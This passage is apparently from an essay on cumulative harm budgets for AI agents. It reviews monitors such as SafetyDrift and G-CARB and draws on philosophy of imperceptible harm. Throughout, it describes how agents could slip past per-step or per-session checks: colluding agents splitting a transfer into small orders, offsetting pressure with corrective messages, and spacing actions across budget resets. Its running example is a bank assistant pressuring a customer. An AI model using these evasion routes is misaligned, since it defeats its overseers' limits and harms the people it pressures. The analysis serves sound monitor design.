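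Zhang and colleagues do prove something similar for expected harm. If every charge is at least the expected harm of its step, given everything known when the step is taken, then the total expected harm stays within the budget, even if the steps aren't independent. But the proof defines total harm as the sum of the harms of single steps, which is the assumption in dispute. Its condition on the charges is also hard to meet, because a best estimate of harm will often be too low, whereas a privacy charge is a proven maximum. In the simulation, the charge was too low for 54% of the actions that went ahead without further checks.

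The operator could make the sum correct by definition, charging each step for the amount by which it increases the harm done so far. If $H_t$ is the harm after step $t$, the charge is $c_t = H_t - H_{t-1}$, and the charges add up to $H_n$ if the run starts with no harm. But this requires measuring the harm done by the conversation so far, which is the job of a trajectory judge. The budget provides a running total and an exact stopping point, while the judge determines the charges. If the judge treats each additional mild message as making no difference, all sixty charges will be zero, and the sorites argument applies again.

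Operators have good reason to err on the side of high charges. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler halved the correct charges, exposure went over the limit in 32% of runs while the ledger showed nothing wrong. When the charges were four times too high, only 5% of proposed purchases, by value, went through, which an operator would notice. Charges that are correct on average can also fail if one event makes many losses worse at once. In runs where the price jump also made purchases harder to reverse, exposure went over the limit 59% of the time.

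### Costs that round to zero

Suppose the scoring software rounds each harm score to one decimal place. Every message in the savings case then scores 0.0 instead of 0.02, and the total is still 0.0 after six thousand messages. Any other score below 0.05 also rounds to zero. These scores already passed the original check on single messages, so the budget catches nothing that check missed.

The simplest fix is to keep more digits and round only when displaying the total. An operator limited to one decimal place can round each cost up, so that every message counts as 0.1 and the agent has to stop after five. This is safe but strict. McMahan and Zhu also round costs, to make planning faster, but they limit the accumulated error so that the agent can exceed the budget only by a small amount chosen in advance.

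More digits don't help if the scorer rates each message as harmless. A language model that grades messages from 0 to 10 may give every polite reminder a 0. The operator could have it grade ten messages together, which might produce a score of 0.2 for the batch. The operator could also set a minimum score, such as 0.01 for every sales message after a refusal, which would stop the agent after fifty messages. The operator can adopt either rule without deciding whether a single reminder does any harm.

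### Harmless steps that combine

If reading the confidential file and sending an email each have a harm score of 0, the total is 0 and no budget will stop the leak. Raising both scores would block a lot of ordinary work. Instead, the score of a step can depend on the steps before it. Sending an email could score 0 in general but use up the whole budget after a confidential read, which turns the two-state monitor into a list of harm scores.

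*G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. It checks everything the agent has done so far for harmful events, such as private data reaching an outside recipient, and records them in a ledger. Reading private data or sending a harmless email doesn't count as an event, but emailing the private data to an outside recipient does. Its "risk budget" is the share of runs in which the operator will accept such an event, and it uses recorded runs to set a threshold for stopping the agent.

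They tested this on 984 recorded runs from each of two models. For comparison, they also tried limiting the share of steps that were harmful. One leak in a run of twenty steps is only 5%, so this share can be small even if every run contains a leak. In three of the four settings they report, limiting the share of harmful steps allowed as many harmful runs as having no guard. Setting the threshold by harmful runs kept the average within the budget. The guarantee applies only to that average, so the runs in any one week could exceed the budget.

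Yu and colleagues also calculate how many harmless emails a checker must block if it ignores the history. Suppose 10% of runs would end in a harmful email, the operator will accept harm in 1%, and the scores look the same in harmful and harmless runs. The checker then has to block at least 90% of the harmful emails, and because it can't tell them apart from the harmless ones, it has to block at least 90% of those too.

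To assign harm scores to combinations of steps, someone has to know which combinations are dangerous. A run of 1,000 steps contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. Nobody can score them all by hand, so the operator has to rely on general rules about, say, private data leaving the company. A dangerous combination that no rule covers won't count against the budget.

### Work split across sessions and agents

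If three assistants each send the savings customer twenty messages, each assistant uses 0.40 of its 0.50 harm budget. All three stay within budget, but the total harm to the customer is 1.20. The same happens if one assistant sends twenty messages in each of three sessions and its budget resets each time.

The obvious reply is to keep one budget per customer instead of per session, so every assistant that writes to her draws on the same 0.50. Privacy researchers do something similar. *From One Query to Many* describes filters that keep a separate budget for each document, and *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* treats colluding accounts as one user who asks all their questions. Under advanced composition, four such accounts together cause roughly twice the privacy loss of one.

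Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's system counts each purchase against the budgets of the agent, its workflow and the company. It reserves the amount in all three budgets before the purchase goes ahead, so two agents can't both spend the last of the money. In one test, colluding agents split a $1.5 million transfer into small orders. Limits on single agents let all of it through, while the shared budget stopped it at $459,000. However, one rogue workflow can use up the shared budget. When this happened in the simulation, a legitimate workflow could do only 48% of its work. Capping each workflow at 60% of the company's budget raised this to 89%.

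Deciding when to reset the budget is harder. When it reset in each of three periods, agents that spread out their actions got 72% of a harmful campaign through. But if it never resets, the bank can send the customer only 25 sales messages in her lifetime. Letting past harm count for less over time, as HRGuard does with its risk score, avoids both a sudden reset and a permanent ban. However, if a tenth of the total fades each day, the assistant can send her two messages a day forever without reaching 0.50.

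A shared ledger also works only if the system can identify messages sent to the same person. The bank can match its own records, but if another bank's assistant is also writing to her, neither bank's ledger includes the other's messages.

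## The case for a harm total that can only rise

A limit on total harm achieves little if the agent can bring the total back down. Suppose the bank's assistant follows every three pressing messages with a corrective one that reminds the savings customer she can leave her money where it is. The scorer still adds 0.02 to the total for each pressing message but subtracts 0.03 for each corrective one, and the limit is 0.50.

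*Gross harm* is the total before subtracting later benefits or repairs, and *net harm* is the total after. A checker that counts gross harm ignores the corrective messages and refuses the 26th pressing message, as before. A checker that counts net harm adds only $3 \times 0.02 - 0.03 = 0.03$ for each group of four messages. After fifteen groups the net total is 0.45, two more pressing messages bring it to 0.49, and the checker refuses the next one, the 48th. By then the customer has received 47 pressing messages, with a gross total of 0.94. If each corrective message subtracted 0.06, the net total would return to zero after every group and the assistant could keep sending pressing messages indefinitely.

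Monotone accounting rules out such credit because no later step can lower the recorded harm. The budget of 0.50 was already monotone as long as no step could earn credit.

### Sums and maxima

A monotone record can be a running sum or a running maximum. If every harm cost $c_t$ is zero or more, the two records after step $t$ are

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + c_t \qquad \text{and} \qquad M_t = \max(M_{t-1},\, c_t).$$

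After sixty mild messages that each score 0.02, the sum is 1.20 but the maximum is still 0.02. The maximum measures only the worst step, so it misses harm that builds up over many small steps. It works better for tracking things like the most sensitive file an agent has read, because reading a second file of the same kind changes little. The two-state monitor that halts emails after a confidential read is a running maximum with two levels.

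*POLAR* (2026) applies the same idea in reverse, with a score that can only fall. It gives each step in a sequence of tool calls a reversibility score between 0 and 1, and the sequence gets the lowest of these scores. One irreversible step therefore reduces the sequence's score to zero. But a sequence of sixty steps that each score 0.98 also scores 0.98, however large their combined effect.

A sum can keep growing, but a maximum on a finite scale eventually stops changing. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026), for example, labels each run with the set of people who may see its data and a level of trust. New data can only shrink the set or lower the trust. With five people and two levels of trust, the label can change at most six times, however long the run lasts.

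### Harm that stays done

The simplest reason to use a harm total that can only rise is that some harm is permanent. If an agent emails a customer file to an outsider and then deletes its own copy, the outsider still has the file.

Net accounting also lets an assistant use good actions to offset later harm. An assistant that began with twenty corrective messages would have a total of −0.60 and could then send 55 pressing messages in a row. The operator can prevent this by not letting the total fall below zero, but the assistant can still alternate between pressing and correcting. Training could make this worse, since corrective messages are easy to write and an agent would learn to produce whatever the scorer counts in its favor.

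A third argument is that a monitor can stop the agent the first time it crosses a limit on gross harm without cutting off a run that would have ended within the limit. No later step can undo the crossing, which makes the limit a safety property. If the limit is instead on net harm at the end of the run, a monitor that stops the assistant at 0.51 might prevent a corrective message that would have brought the total down to 0.48.

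This argument is weakened by the fact that an operator can also set a safety property for net harm, by requiring that it never exceed the limit. The checker applied this rule when it refused the 48th pressing message. The case against net accounting therefore depends mostly on the permanence of some harms and on the risk that an agent will do good to earn permission for later harm.

### SafetyDrift

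Dhodapkar and Pishori built a monitor around a partly monotone record, which has three parts:

- *Data exposure* is the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, on a five-level scale from none to credentials such as passwords.
- *Tool power* is the most powerful kind of tool the agent has used, on a four-level scale from reading files to using the network.
- *Reversibility* has three levels and is meant to show whether the agent's actions can be undone.

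If the record is $(d, t, r)$ and the next step has values $(d', t', r')$, the new record is

$$(\max(d, d'),\; \max(t, t'),\; r').$$

The record keeps a running maximum only for data exposure and tool power. Each new step overwrites the reversibility value, so a harmless lookup after an irreversible payment changes the record back to reversible.

Twelve rules sort the 60 possible records into five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. For the agent that summarises customer feedback, the level becomes mild if the personal details it reads count as sensitive, and stays mild when the agent saves them to a working file. Sending the external email uses the network irreversibly, so the level jumps straight to violated, where it stays by definition.

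These rules would be little use in the savings case. If the assistant had read sensitive data about the customer, its first email would count as a violation, but if it had read only public product pages, the run would still count as safe after sixty messages.

To test the monitor, Dhodapkar and Pishori had Claude Sonnet work through 40 simulated tasks, five to ten times each. This gave 357 runs with 2,947 steps in total:

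| Type of task | Runs | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 |

Data from 285 of the runs provided estimates, for each type of task, of how often an agent moves from one risk level to another. The monitor looks up its forecasts in these estimates. In communication tasks, an agent at the mild level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In the two technical categories, the chance was below 5% whatever the agent's current level.

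The other 72 runs served as a test, and 38 of them contained a violation. For comparison, Claude Haiku judged each step, either alone or with the three most recent actions:

| Monitor | Violating runs detected | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% |
| Claude Haiku, one step at a time | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Haiku, with three recent actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| Keyword rules | 44.7% | 55.9% |

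SafetyDrift gave an average of 3.7 steps' warning, and each lookup took almost no time, compared with about 0.6 seconds for the language model.

Much of this success may come from knowing the type of task, which the monitor receives at the start. Across all 357 runs, flagging every communication and data-handling run without looking at any steps would catch 180 of the 186 violating runs (96.8%) and flag 20 of the 171 safe ones (11.7%). These figures are almost the same as SafetyDrift's. Dhodapkar and Pishori do not mention telling Claude Haiku the type of task, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether a record of the past beats a judge that looks at one step.

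The labels also favour the monitor. Fixed rules labelled about 85% of the steps, Claude Haiku labelled the rest, and the monitor classifies steps in the same way. The monitor was therefore predicting the output of its own rules. Those rules don't take an email's contents into account, so a judge that read a harmless summary and correctly passed it could be marked wrong.

It is also unclear how much the record of data exposure helps. When Dhodapkar and Pishori removed it, the model's accuracy at predicting the next state rose from 74.0% to 80.9%. They kept it because without it the rules can't distinguish a leak of credentials from the publication of a public document. Finally, all 357 runs used the same model as the agent. Another 19 runs with Claude Haiku showed a similar pattern, but that is too few to show that other models behave the same way.

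### A model in which no task ends

Dhodapkar and Pishori claim that every unsupervised agent will eventually violate safety. In their model, the probability of an eventual violation is exactly 1 from every risk level. But 171 of their 357 runs had no violation, and in the two technical categories only 3% and 4% of runs had one.

The claim follows from the model's assumptions. The model is a *Markov chain*, which means the chance of moving to each risk level depends only on the present level. An agent can reach a violation from every level and can never leave it, and the model has no state for a finished task, so every run continues until the agent commits a violation. At the critical level, the chance of a violation is about 7% per step, so the chance of avoiding one for $n$ steps is $0.93^n$, which is 48% for ten steps but only 0.07% for a hundred. If each step also had a 10% chance of finishing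 the task, only 7 in 17 of these runs, or about 41%, would ever reach a violation.

Dhodapkar and Pishori attribute the result to monotonicity, but it would hold even if the risk level could fall. An agent that moved between safe and critical forever would still eventually commit a violation if each visit to critical carried the same small risk. They acknowledge that agents finish their tasks and stop, and that the risk within the expected length of a task is the more useful figure.

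### Agents that keep working

A total that never falls is a problem for agents that keep working. If every reminder costs 0.02 and the assistant has one total for all its work, it must stop after sending one reminder to each of 25 customers. An agent will eventually reach any fixed limit if its work keeps adding at least some minimum amount of harm. A running maximum stops rising at the top of its scale, but whatever the top level forbids then stays forbidden.

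Security researchers call this problem *label creep*. In *information-flow control*, software labels data by how sensitive or trustworthy it is, and anything made from that data inherits the most restrictive label among its sources. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) applies this to agents and says that labelling a model's response by everything the model has read may be "overly conservative". One alternative is to identify which messages influenced the response and regenerate it from those alone, which may justify a less restrictive label.

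Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated label creep in groups of agents, without using a language model. An agent that received sensitive information kept the sensitive label for the rest of the task. They measured the share of tool calls that introduced this label or ran under it. A strict policy might block those calls, but the measure doesn't show how many tasks would fail as a result. When agents had to pass information through one another, longer tasks made more of the label's spread avoidable in principle, because direct links would have prevented it. Using more agents, linking them directly and giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them all reduced the spread. Labels spread even with ideal links, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems need controlled ways to lower them.

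Kravchenko and colleagues counted failures on 20 multi-step corporate tasks. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent's model, their system completed 88% of runs, but only 35.0% when they removed its suggestions for what to do after a block. No attack succeeded in either version. *APPA* is an industry preprint, and the runs repeat the same 20 tasks. The objection is therefore serious in practice, but there may well be a way to answer it without giving up the record.

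### Letting old harm fade

The simplest answer is to let past harm count for less over time. Suppose the total keeps a fraction $\gamma$ of its value each day and the agent adds $x$ a day. The total then approaches

$$\frac{x}{1-\gamma},$$

and it stays within the limit $B$ forever if $x \le B(1-\gamma)$. This is why the assistant could send two messages a day forever when a tenth of the total faded each day. Decay therefore turns a limit on total harm into a limit on the rate of harm.

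Letting the total decay makes sense if the harm itself fades. A customer may recover from three reminders in a month, but a leaked file is still leaked a year later. The operator could let the record of pressure on customers decay and keep the record of leaks permanently. The right rate of decay would depend on how quickly people recover from pressure, which is hard to know.

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) combines lasting and recent evidence in one risk score. In its invented scenarios, when a harmful request is split into fragments, the score rises with almost every new fragment. Another part of the score tracks whether a model is refusing less often, using only a window of recent messages. This part is uninformative until the window fills, so using a window can delay the detection of new harm as well as discard evidence of old harm.

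Averaging goes further than decay. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) estimates the chance that at least one of an agent's skills causes a violation. This chance approaches 100% as the agent gains more skills. The paper corrects for this by averaging over how often the agent uses each skill, so a hundred skills at 1% each give a figure of 1%. But harmless work can then hide harmful work. If an agent uses a skill with a 50% risk once and harmless skills 99 times, the corrected figure is about 0.7%.

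### Human resets and single exceptions

A manager could also review the conversation and reset the total to zero. In the savings case, two resets would let the assistant send all sixty messages in batches of 25, 25 and ten. Each reset might look reasonable to a manager who sees only the mild messages sent since the last reset. The manager should therefore also see the lifetime total, which no reset changes.

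Security systems often allow narrower exceptions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes two kinds. *Declassification* permits a specified release of sensitive information, and *endorsement* lets an agent treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose. *Agent libOS* (2026) makes a release valid only once, for one agent, one destination and one exact piece of content.

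In Kravchenko and colleagues' system, a person, a fixed rule or a second model can approve one specific action, and the approval does not change the record. They prove that if the label is too restrictive for an action, reading more data can never make the action permissible, so the agent needs an approval or a trusted transformation, such as software that removes personal details.

In the savings case, this would let a manager approve message 26, which would raise the total to 0.52. Message 27 would then need its own approval. Sending all sixty messages would take 35 approvals, so the manager would have many chances to notice what was happening. But the manager might stop reading the requests after the first ten, and Kravchenko and colleagues leave such approval fatigue to future work.

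The system can also keep risky material out of the main record. To read an untrusted web page, the agent opens a temporary branch that starts with the main run's label. The branch can return an answer in a fixed form, such as a ticket number and severity level, and the system then discards everything else the branch read. If the operator has decided to trust such answers, the main run's label doesn't change. Any email sent from the branch still goes into a shared log that only grows, because closing the branch doesn't undo the email. Without these branches, the completion rate on the corporate tasks fell from 88% to 56.5%.

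### Credit for verified repair

The assistant earned its credit of 0.03 for sending a corrective message, whether or not the customer felt relieved. A stricter operator could give credit only after verifying a repair, and never more than the harm repaired. For example, if the purchasing agent cancels a $90 order and the refund arrives, its spending total can safely fall by $90.

The operator then needs two records, one of gross harm, which never falls, and one of outstanding harm, which verified repairs can lower. Each can have its own limit, such as 1.00 for gross harm and 0.50 for outstanding harm. With a limit on outstanding harm alone, an agent could cause harm and repair it forever. That might be tolerable for cancelled orders, but sixty apologies for sixty pressuring messages would bother a customer further. It is also much easier to verify a refund than to verify that an apology helped.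 The bank can find the refund in its accounts, but it may have to send the customer another message to learn whether she feels less pressured, and that message could add to the pressure.

### Whether benefits can offset harms

An operator may still want to give some credit for benefits that repair nothing. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, show how to do this without treating harm and benefit as equal. They compare what happened to a person with what would have happened under a default action, such as giving no treatment. If $U$ is how well off the person is and $U^*$ is how well off they would have been by default, then

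$$\text{harm} = \max(0,\, U^* - U), \qquad \text{benefit} = \max(0,\, U - U^*).$$

The average gain from an action equals its average benefit minus its average harm, neither of which can be negative. Anyone who looks only at the average gain is therefore using net accounting.

Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The other cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%. Out of every 100 patients, the first treatment saves 30 who would have died and kills none, while the second saves 40 who would have died and kills 10 who would have lived. Subtracting the deaths caused from the lives saved gives 30 for both treatments. Richens and colleagues argue that doctors prefer the first because it does no harm.

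To reflect this preference, they weight harm by $1+\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the decision-maker's *harm aversion*. Harm then needs $1+\lambda$ times as much benefit to make up for it. They work with single actions, but the same exchange rate could apply to the savings total, by dividing each credit of 0.03 by $1+\lambda$:

| Harm aversion $\lambda$ | Credit per corrective message | First pressing message refused |
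|---|---|---|
| 0 (net accounting) | 0.030 | 48th |
| 1 | 0.015 | 33rd |
| 2 | 0.010 | 30th |
| 9 | 0.003 | 27th |
| No credit (gross accounting) | 0 | 26th |

Gross and net accounting are thus two ends of a scale. Giving harm more weight need not sacrifice much benefit. In a model of doses of the drug aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues found that a lower dose could reduce expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the treatment's effect.

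*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default level of welfare instead of a default action. An event harms someone only if it leaves them below that level and an alternative would have left them better off. In the paper's example, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid a crash that would have injured its driver, Bob, much more severely than the fence does. The car did not harm Bob if the default is the worse crash, but it may have if the default is arriving unhurt.

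In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern measure harm by how far the outcome falls below the default, or below the better alternative if that is lower than the default. Gains above the default do not offset harm. Where a 20% tip is customary, for instance, tips of 20% and 30% both do zero harm, so the generous tip does not make up for a low one the next day. They also allow a neutral range between harm and benefit. If everyone expects a birthday present worth $15 to $20, a child is harmed only by a present worth less than $15 and benefits only from one worth more than $20.

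This supports refusing credit for surplus benefits, but it doesn't settle whether a corrective message should reduce the harm total. That depends on whether we assess each message separately or the conversation as a whole, which the formal definition doesn't specify. A message that presses the customer does its harm before the correction, but over the whole conversation, a correction that brings the customer back to the default removes that harm. An operator who wants to stop an agent midway has to go by the harm so far, which favours a gross record, with credit only for repairs that have already worked.

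The choice of default also matters. Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is no treatment, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. Likewise, if the default is silence, a bank assistant that fails to warn a customer about fraud adds nothing to its harm total. Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition sometimes blames harmless actions and is too hard to compute except in simple models. Beckers and colleagues accept that computing it is intractable in general, but expect most practical cases to be small enough to compute.

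### One total per person

With a single total for everyone, a benefit to one person can offset harm to another. Beckers and colleagues discuss the case of Billy, a healthy man whose organs could save five patients. Killing him gives the higher total welfare. But if the default is that everyone stays in their present state of health, taking Billy's organs harms him and leaving him alone harms nobody, so leaving him alone does the least harm. Similarly, the bank's assistant should not be allowed to pressure one customer because it gave five others good advice.

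Separate totals also let an agent serve many people. An assistant that sends one reminder to each of 1,000 customers adds 20 to a shared total, but no customer's total exceeds 0.02. However, overall harm can be large while every customer's total stays below the personal limit. If all 1,000 customers were at 0.48, the checker would not intervene.

Beckers and colleagues suggest adding up the harm to individuals and including a penalty when a group identified in advance suffers much more than average. If a bank named customers over seventy as such a group, it would notice if its assistant put most of its pressure on them, even if each customer's total stayed below 0.50. But separate totals don't help when an agent serves the same person for decades, so the bank would still have to make old pressure count for less over time.

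## Whether each step does a little harm or none

These totals grow only because the scorer gives each message a harm score above zero. If a mild message does 0.02 of harm, a scorer with enough decimal places can record it, and the sum will show the harm done by sixty of them. But perhaps the savings customer feels no different after any one message than she did before it. An accurate scorer might then record sixty zeros, and the harm would show up only in the conversation as a whole. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether harm can build up this way. Most of their examples involve pain, which is simpler than pressure.

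### The self-torturer

The best-known example comes from Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). A woman wears a device for the rest of her life that passes an electric current through her body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 to 1,000. Once a week she may turn it up one setting and receive $10,000, but she can never turn it down. Before the offers begin, she tries out the settings and can tell distant ones apart, but she feels no difference between neighbouring ones.

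Every week she seems to have the same good reason to turn the dial, because she gains $10,000 and feels no worse. After 1,000 turns she has $10 million and is in so much pain that she would give back all the money to return to 0.

Quinn's remedy is for her to choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it. If she chooses setting 15, she should refuse the next $10,000 when she gets there, even though she would then prefer to accept it. This conflicts with the standard theory of rational choice, which lets people revise a plan whenever a different one would serve them better. White (2017) describes plan-based solutions as the most common approach to the puzzle, but argues that they are incomplete until their defenders explain what makes a plan reasonable and why she shouldn't drop it at setting 15.

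A cumulative budget is a plan of this kind, enforced by software. An operator who allows 25 sales messages doesn't have to show that the 26th would do harm, so a fixed limit can make sense even if no single message does harm.

Portmore gives another defense of stopping in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?* He argues that even if turning the dial would be better for the self-torturer at every setting, at some settings it might not be what she ought to do, because it fails some other requirement.

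### Vague projects

Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, reject the idea that the self-torturer needs to choose a setting in advance. She wants to make enough money and to live a relatively pain-free life. They call these *vague projects*, meaning that no particular moment completes them. Nobody can tell from one week whether her life is relatively pain-free, so we have to assess that project over the whole period. The project fails if she never stops, so rationality requires her to stop somewhere. It also permits her to stop at any of a range of settings, none of which is the best, even if another turn looks better on its own.

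This view favours judging the whole trajectory. It also provides an answer for the bank manager who asks why the assistant stopped at message 23. The judge had to stop it somewhere within a range of messages, and 23 was in that range. But the judge still needs a way to recognise the range before the conversation passes it.

The philosopher Richard Chappell objects in *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) that our interest in avoiding pain is graded, not vague. Less pain is better at every level, and we don't stop caring at some vague point where we are "pain-free enough". So if a turn of the dial adds any pain, it does some harm. Something similar seems true of the savings customer, who is better off with less pressure whether or not the word "manipulative" applies.

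### Whether the puzzle is a heap paradox

Elson (2016), in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that the standard theory can handle the self-torturer because her reasoning is a sorites argument. He starts with an easier case from Richard Tuck. A shepherd wants to build a cairn, a heap of stones that marks a path, before nightfall. Because "cairn" is a vague word, one stone never seems to make the difference between a cairn and something less, so he keeps putting off the work and ends up with no cairn.

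The self-torturer's goals contain no such word, since she simply wants less pain and more money. Elson thinks the vagueness is in whether the next turn is worth $10,000. He first imagines a version in which she knows her preferences exactly. Each turn brings 5 units of benefit from the money, while her total pain, measured in the same units, grows by about a third. The tenth turn adds about 4.3 units of pain and the eleventh about 5.8, so she should stop at setting 10. Real preferences are less exact, so the best stopping point becomes a borderline range. "One more turn is always worth it" is then a tolerance principle, and it is false even though nobody can say where it fails. Elson thinks she should stop anywhere in the borderline range, because she would definitely do worse by stopping outside it.

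Asgeirsson replies that the links in this chain, unlike the links in a real sorites, don't depend on one another. At any setting, the self-torturer can consider the offer afresh and see that she would gain $10,000 and feel no worse, so her reasons are as good at setting 700 as at setting 7. He therefore argues that a logic that forbids chaining would not remove the puzzle.

Elson and Asgeirsson seem to be talking about different cases. Elson sets imperceptibility aside and supposes that each turn may hurt slightly more, while Asgeirsson keeps Quinn's assumption that it doesn't. Elson concedes that if the increases were truly imperceptible, it would be hard to justify ever refusing the money. So we need to know whether Quinn's assumption makes sense, that is, whether a thousand changes can take her from comfort to agony if none of them makes her feel any worse.

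### Indirect comparison

Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, argue that neighbouring settings can't all feel the same to the self-torturer. She could work through the dial from 0 to 1,000 and write down how she feels at each setting, using labels such as "no discomfort" and "great pain". If every report matched the one before, she would write "no discomfort" at 1,000, where she is in great pain, so at least one report has to change along the way.

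Her reports may vary even at the same setting, because nerves are noisy. Voorhoeve and Binmore therefore describe a setting by the probability of each report, an approach they trace to Arntzenius and McCarthy's *Self Torture and Group Beneficence* (1997). In one of their invented examples, she has an 18% chance of slight discomfort at any moment at setting 10, and a 19% chance at setting 11. She might well decide that $10,000 is worth the extra percentage point for the rest of her life, but the turn still does her a little harm.

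Two settings can also seem identical when she compares them directly but differ when she compares each with a third. Suppose she reports "very great pain" half the time at both 750 and 751 when she switches back and forth between them, but 49% of the time at 750 and 51% at 751 when she comes to each directly from 0. Switching between the two hides this difference because what she feels at one setting depends on what she felt just before.

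To explain why each turn looks free, Voorhoeve and Binmore use research by Amos Tversky and Ariel Rubinstein on how people choose between options with several features. People often ignore a feature if the options are similar on it, and decide by the others. This saves effort but can lead them in a circle, as with three job applicants:

| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 6 |
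| Y | 3 | 4 |
| Z | 4 | 2 |

An employer who ignores a difference of 1 in intelligence will prefer X to Y, and Y to Z, because of their experience. But X and Z differ noticeably in both intelligence and experience, and if the employer decides between them by intelligence, he will prefer Z to X. The self-torturer makes the same mistake when she ignores the pain each time she compares neighbouring settings, then finds that it matters most when she compares setting 1,000 with setting 0.

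She can avoid this by comparing distant settings with a fixed baseline and putting a dollar value on each. Ranking the settings by these values can't produce a cycle. If moving from 0 to setting 11, with the money that comes with it, is worth $60,000 to her, and she would pay $50,000 to avoid moving to 749, then 11 is better than 749.

A checker ignores small differences in the same way if it passes message 37 because the conversation is much the same as it was after message 36. An anchored check would avoid this by comparing the conversation after each message with the same baseline. Voorhoeve and Binmore warn that this method fails close to the baseline, where everything looks similar again. For the first few messages, a plainly coercive conversation might be a better baseline than an empty one.

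Whether a reviewer sees cases separately or together also matters. Raffman suggests that people may put two colour patches in different categories when they see each alone but in the same category when they see them together, and Andreou (2015) finds this plausible in *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*. If reviewers judge conversations in the same way, an operator who always shows them neighbouring prefixes together will rarely learn that anything has changed.

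### The harmless torturers

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a case with a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button once, which increases every victim's pain by an amount too small to notice. After all thousand presses, the victims are in severe pain, but each torturer can claim that he made no noticeable difference to anyone.

Parfit thought an act could be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. He also thought pain could get worse without the sufferer noticing. *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* (Shrader-Frechette, 1987) sets out Parfit's argument for the second claim. A thousand thirsty men in a desert will share the water in a cart, which holds a tenth of a pint for each of them, and nine hundred people can each add a pint. No man notices the effect of one added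 pint. But if no addition eased his thirst at all, it would be at least as bad with a whole pint to drink as with a tenth of one. That is absurd, so Parfit concluded that pain can ease or worsen by amounts too small to notice.

Shrader-Frechette agrees that we shouldn't ignore such effects but doubts the argument, which assumes that "at least as bad as" is transitive. She asks how anyone could know this if people can be wrong about their own pain. She also thinks pain is a poor model for harm in general, since a small dose of a dangerous chemical may cause no pain. She would measure the increase in risk instead, which a checker could add up without knowing what anyone felt.

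Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, defends Parfit by separating how a pain feels from what the victim believes about it. To compare pains at different times, a victim has to rely on memory, which doesn't keep every detail, so a pain could feel very slightly worse without her being able to tell. Chappell argues that this must happen somewhere in the series, because if each state felt exactly like the one before, the last would feel exactly like the first.

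He then works out an average. A thousand presses take each victim from no pain to the full torture, so each press adds, on average, a thousandth of it. Each press affects a thousand victims, so it does as much harm as fully torturing one person. The savings assistant has only one victim, so each of its messages does, on average, a sixtieth of the total harm, which is small but not zero. If Chappell is right, the remedy is to measure harm more finely and keep a running total.

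### Kagan's threshold argument

Sometimes most acts in a series really do make no difference, because the harm comes all at once. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, discusses someone who buys a chicken from a supermarket. One purchase probably doesn't change how many chickens the shop orders, yet the farms would raise far fewer if hundreds of thousands of people stopped buying them. *Consequentialism and Individual Impact* (2011), Chappell's commentary on the article, explains why the single purchase still matters. Somewhere there is a threshold at which one more sale triggers a larger order. If sales trigger an order of 1,000 chickens once in every 1,000 purchases, and a buyer has no idea which purchase will do it, the expected harm of buying one is

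$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times 1{,}000 = 1 \text{ chicken}.$$

If a step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering a loss of 1,000, its expected harm is 1, the same as if it were certain to do a harm of 1. In *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), Chappell concludes that expected harm is about the same whether many acts each do a little harm or a few acts do a lot.

This helps an operator who doesn't know whether pressure does harm gradually or all at once. Perhaps only one of the sixty messages harms the customer, by breaking her resistance, and it does all 1.20 of the harm. If each message is equally likely to be that one, each has an expected harm of $1.20/60 = 0.02$, the same as its score. A budget of 0.50 would therefore stop the assistant after 25 messages in either case. If the harm is gradual, the customer has suffered 0.50 by then. If it comes all at once, there is a 42% chance that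 she has suffered the full 1.20 and a 58% chance that she has suffered none.

The calculation is less reliable when somebody knows where the thresholds are likely to be. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) reports an argument by Budolfson that we might learn enough about the buffers in a supply chain to be confident that we are far from any threshold. The expected harm of one purchase would then be much smaller than the average. Similarly, the second message is much less likely than the fortieth to break the customer's resistance, so its expected harm should be smaller.

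However, the estimates for single messages must still be consistent with the risk of the whole campaign. If a scorer gives each message a 0.1% chance of being the one that breaks her resistance, the chance that one of sixty messages will do so is only about 6%. An operator who knows that campaigns this long wear down half of all customers can tell that the scorer's estimates are too low, even though each one looks reasonable.

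### Nefsky's objection

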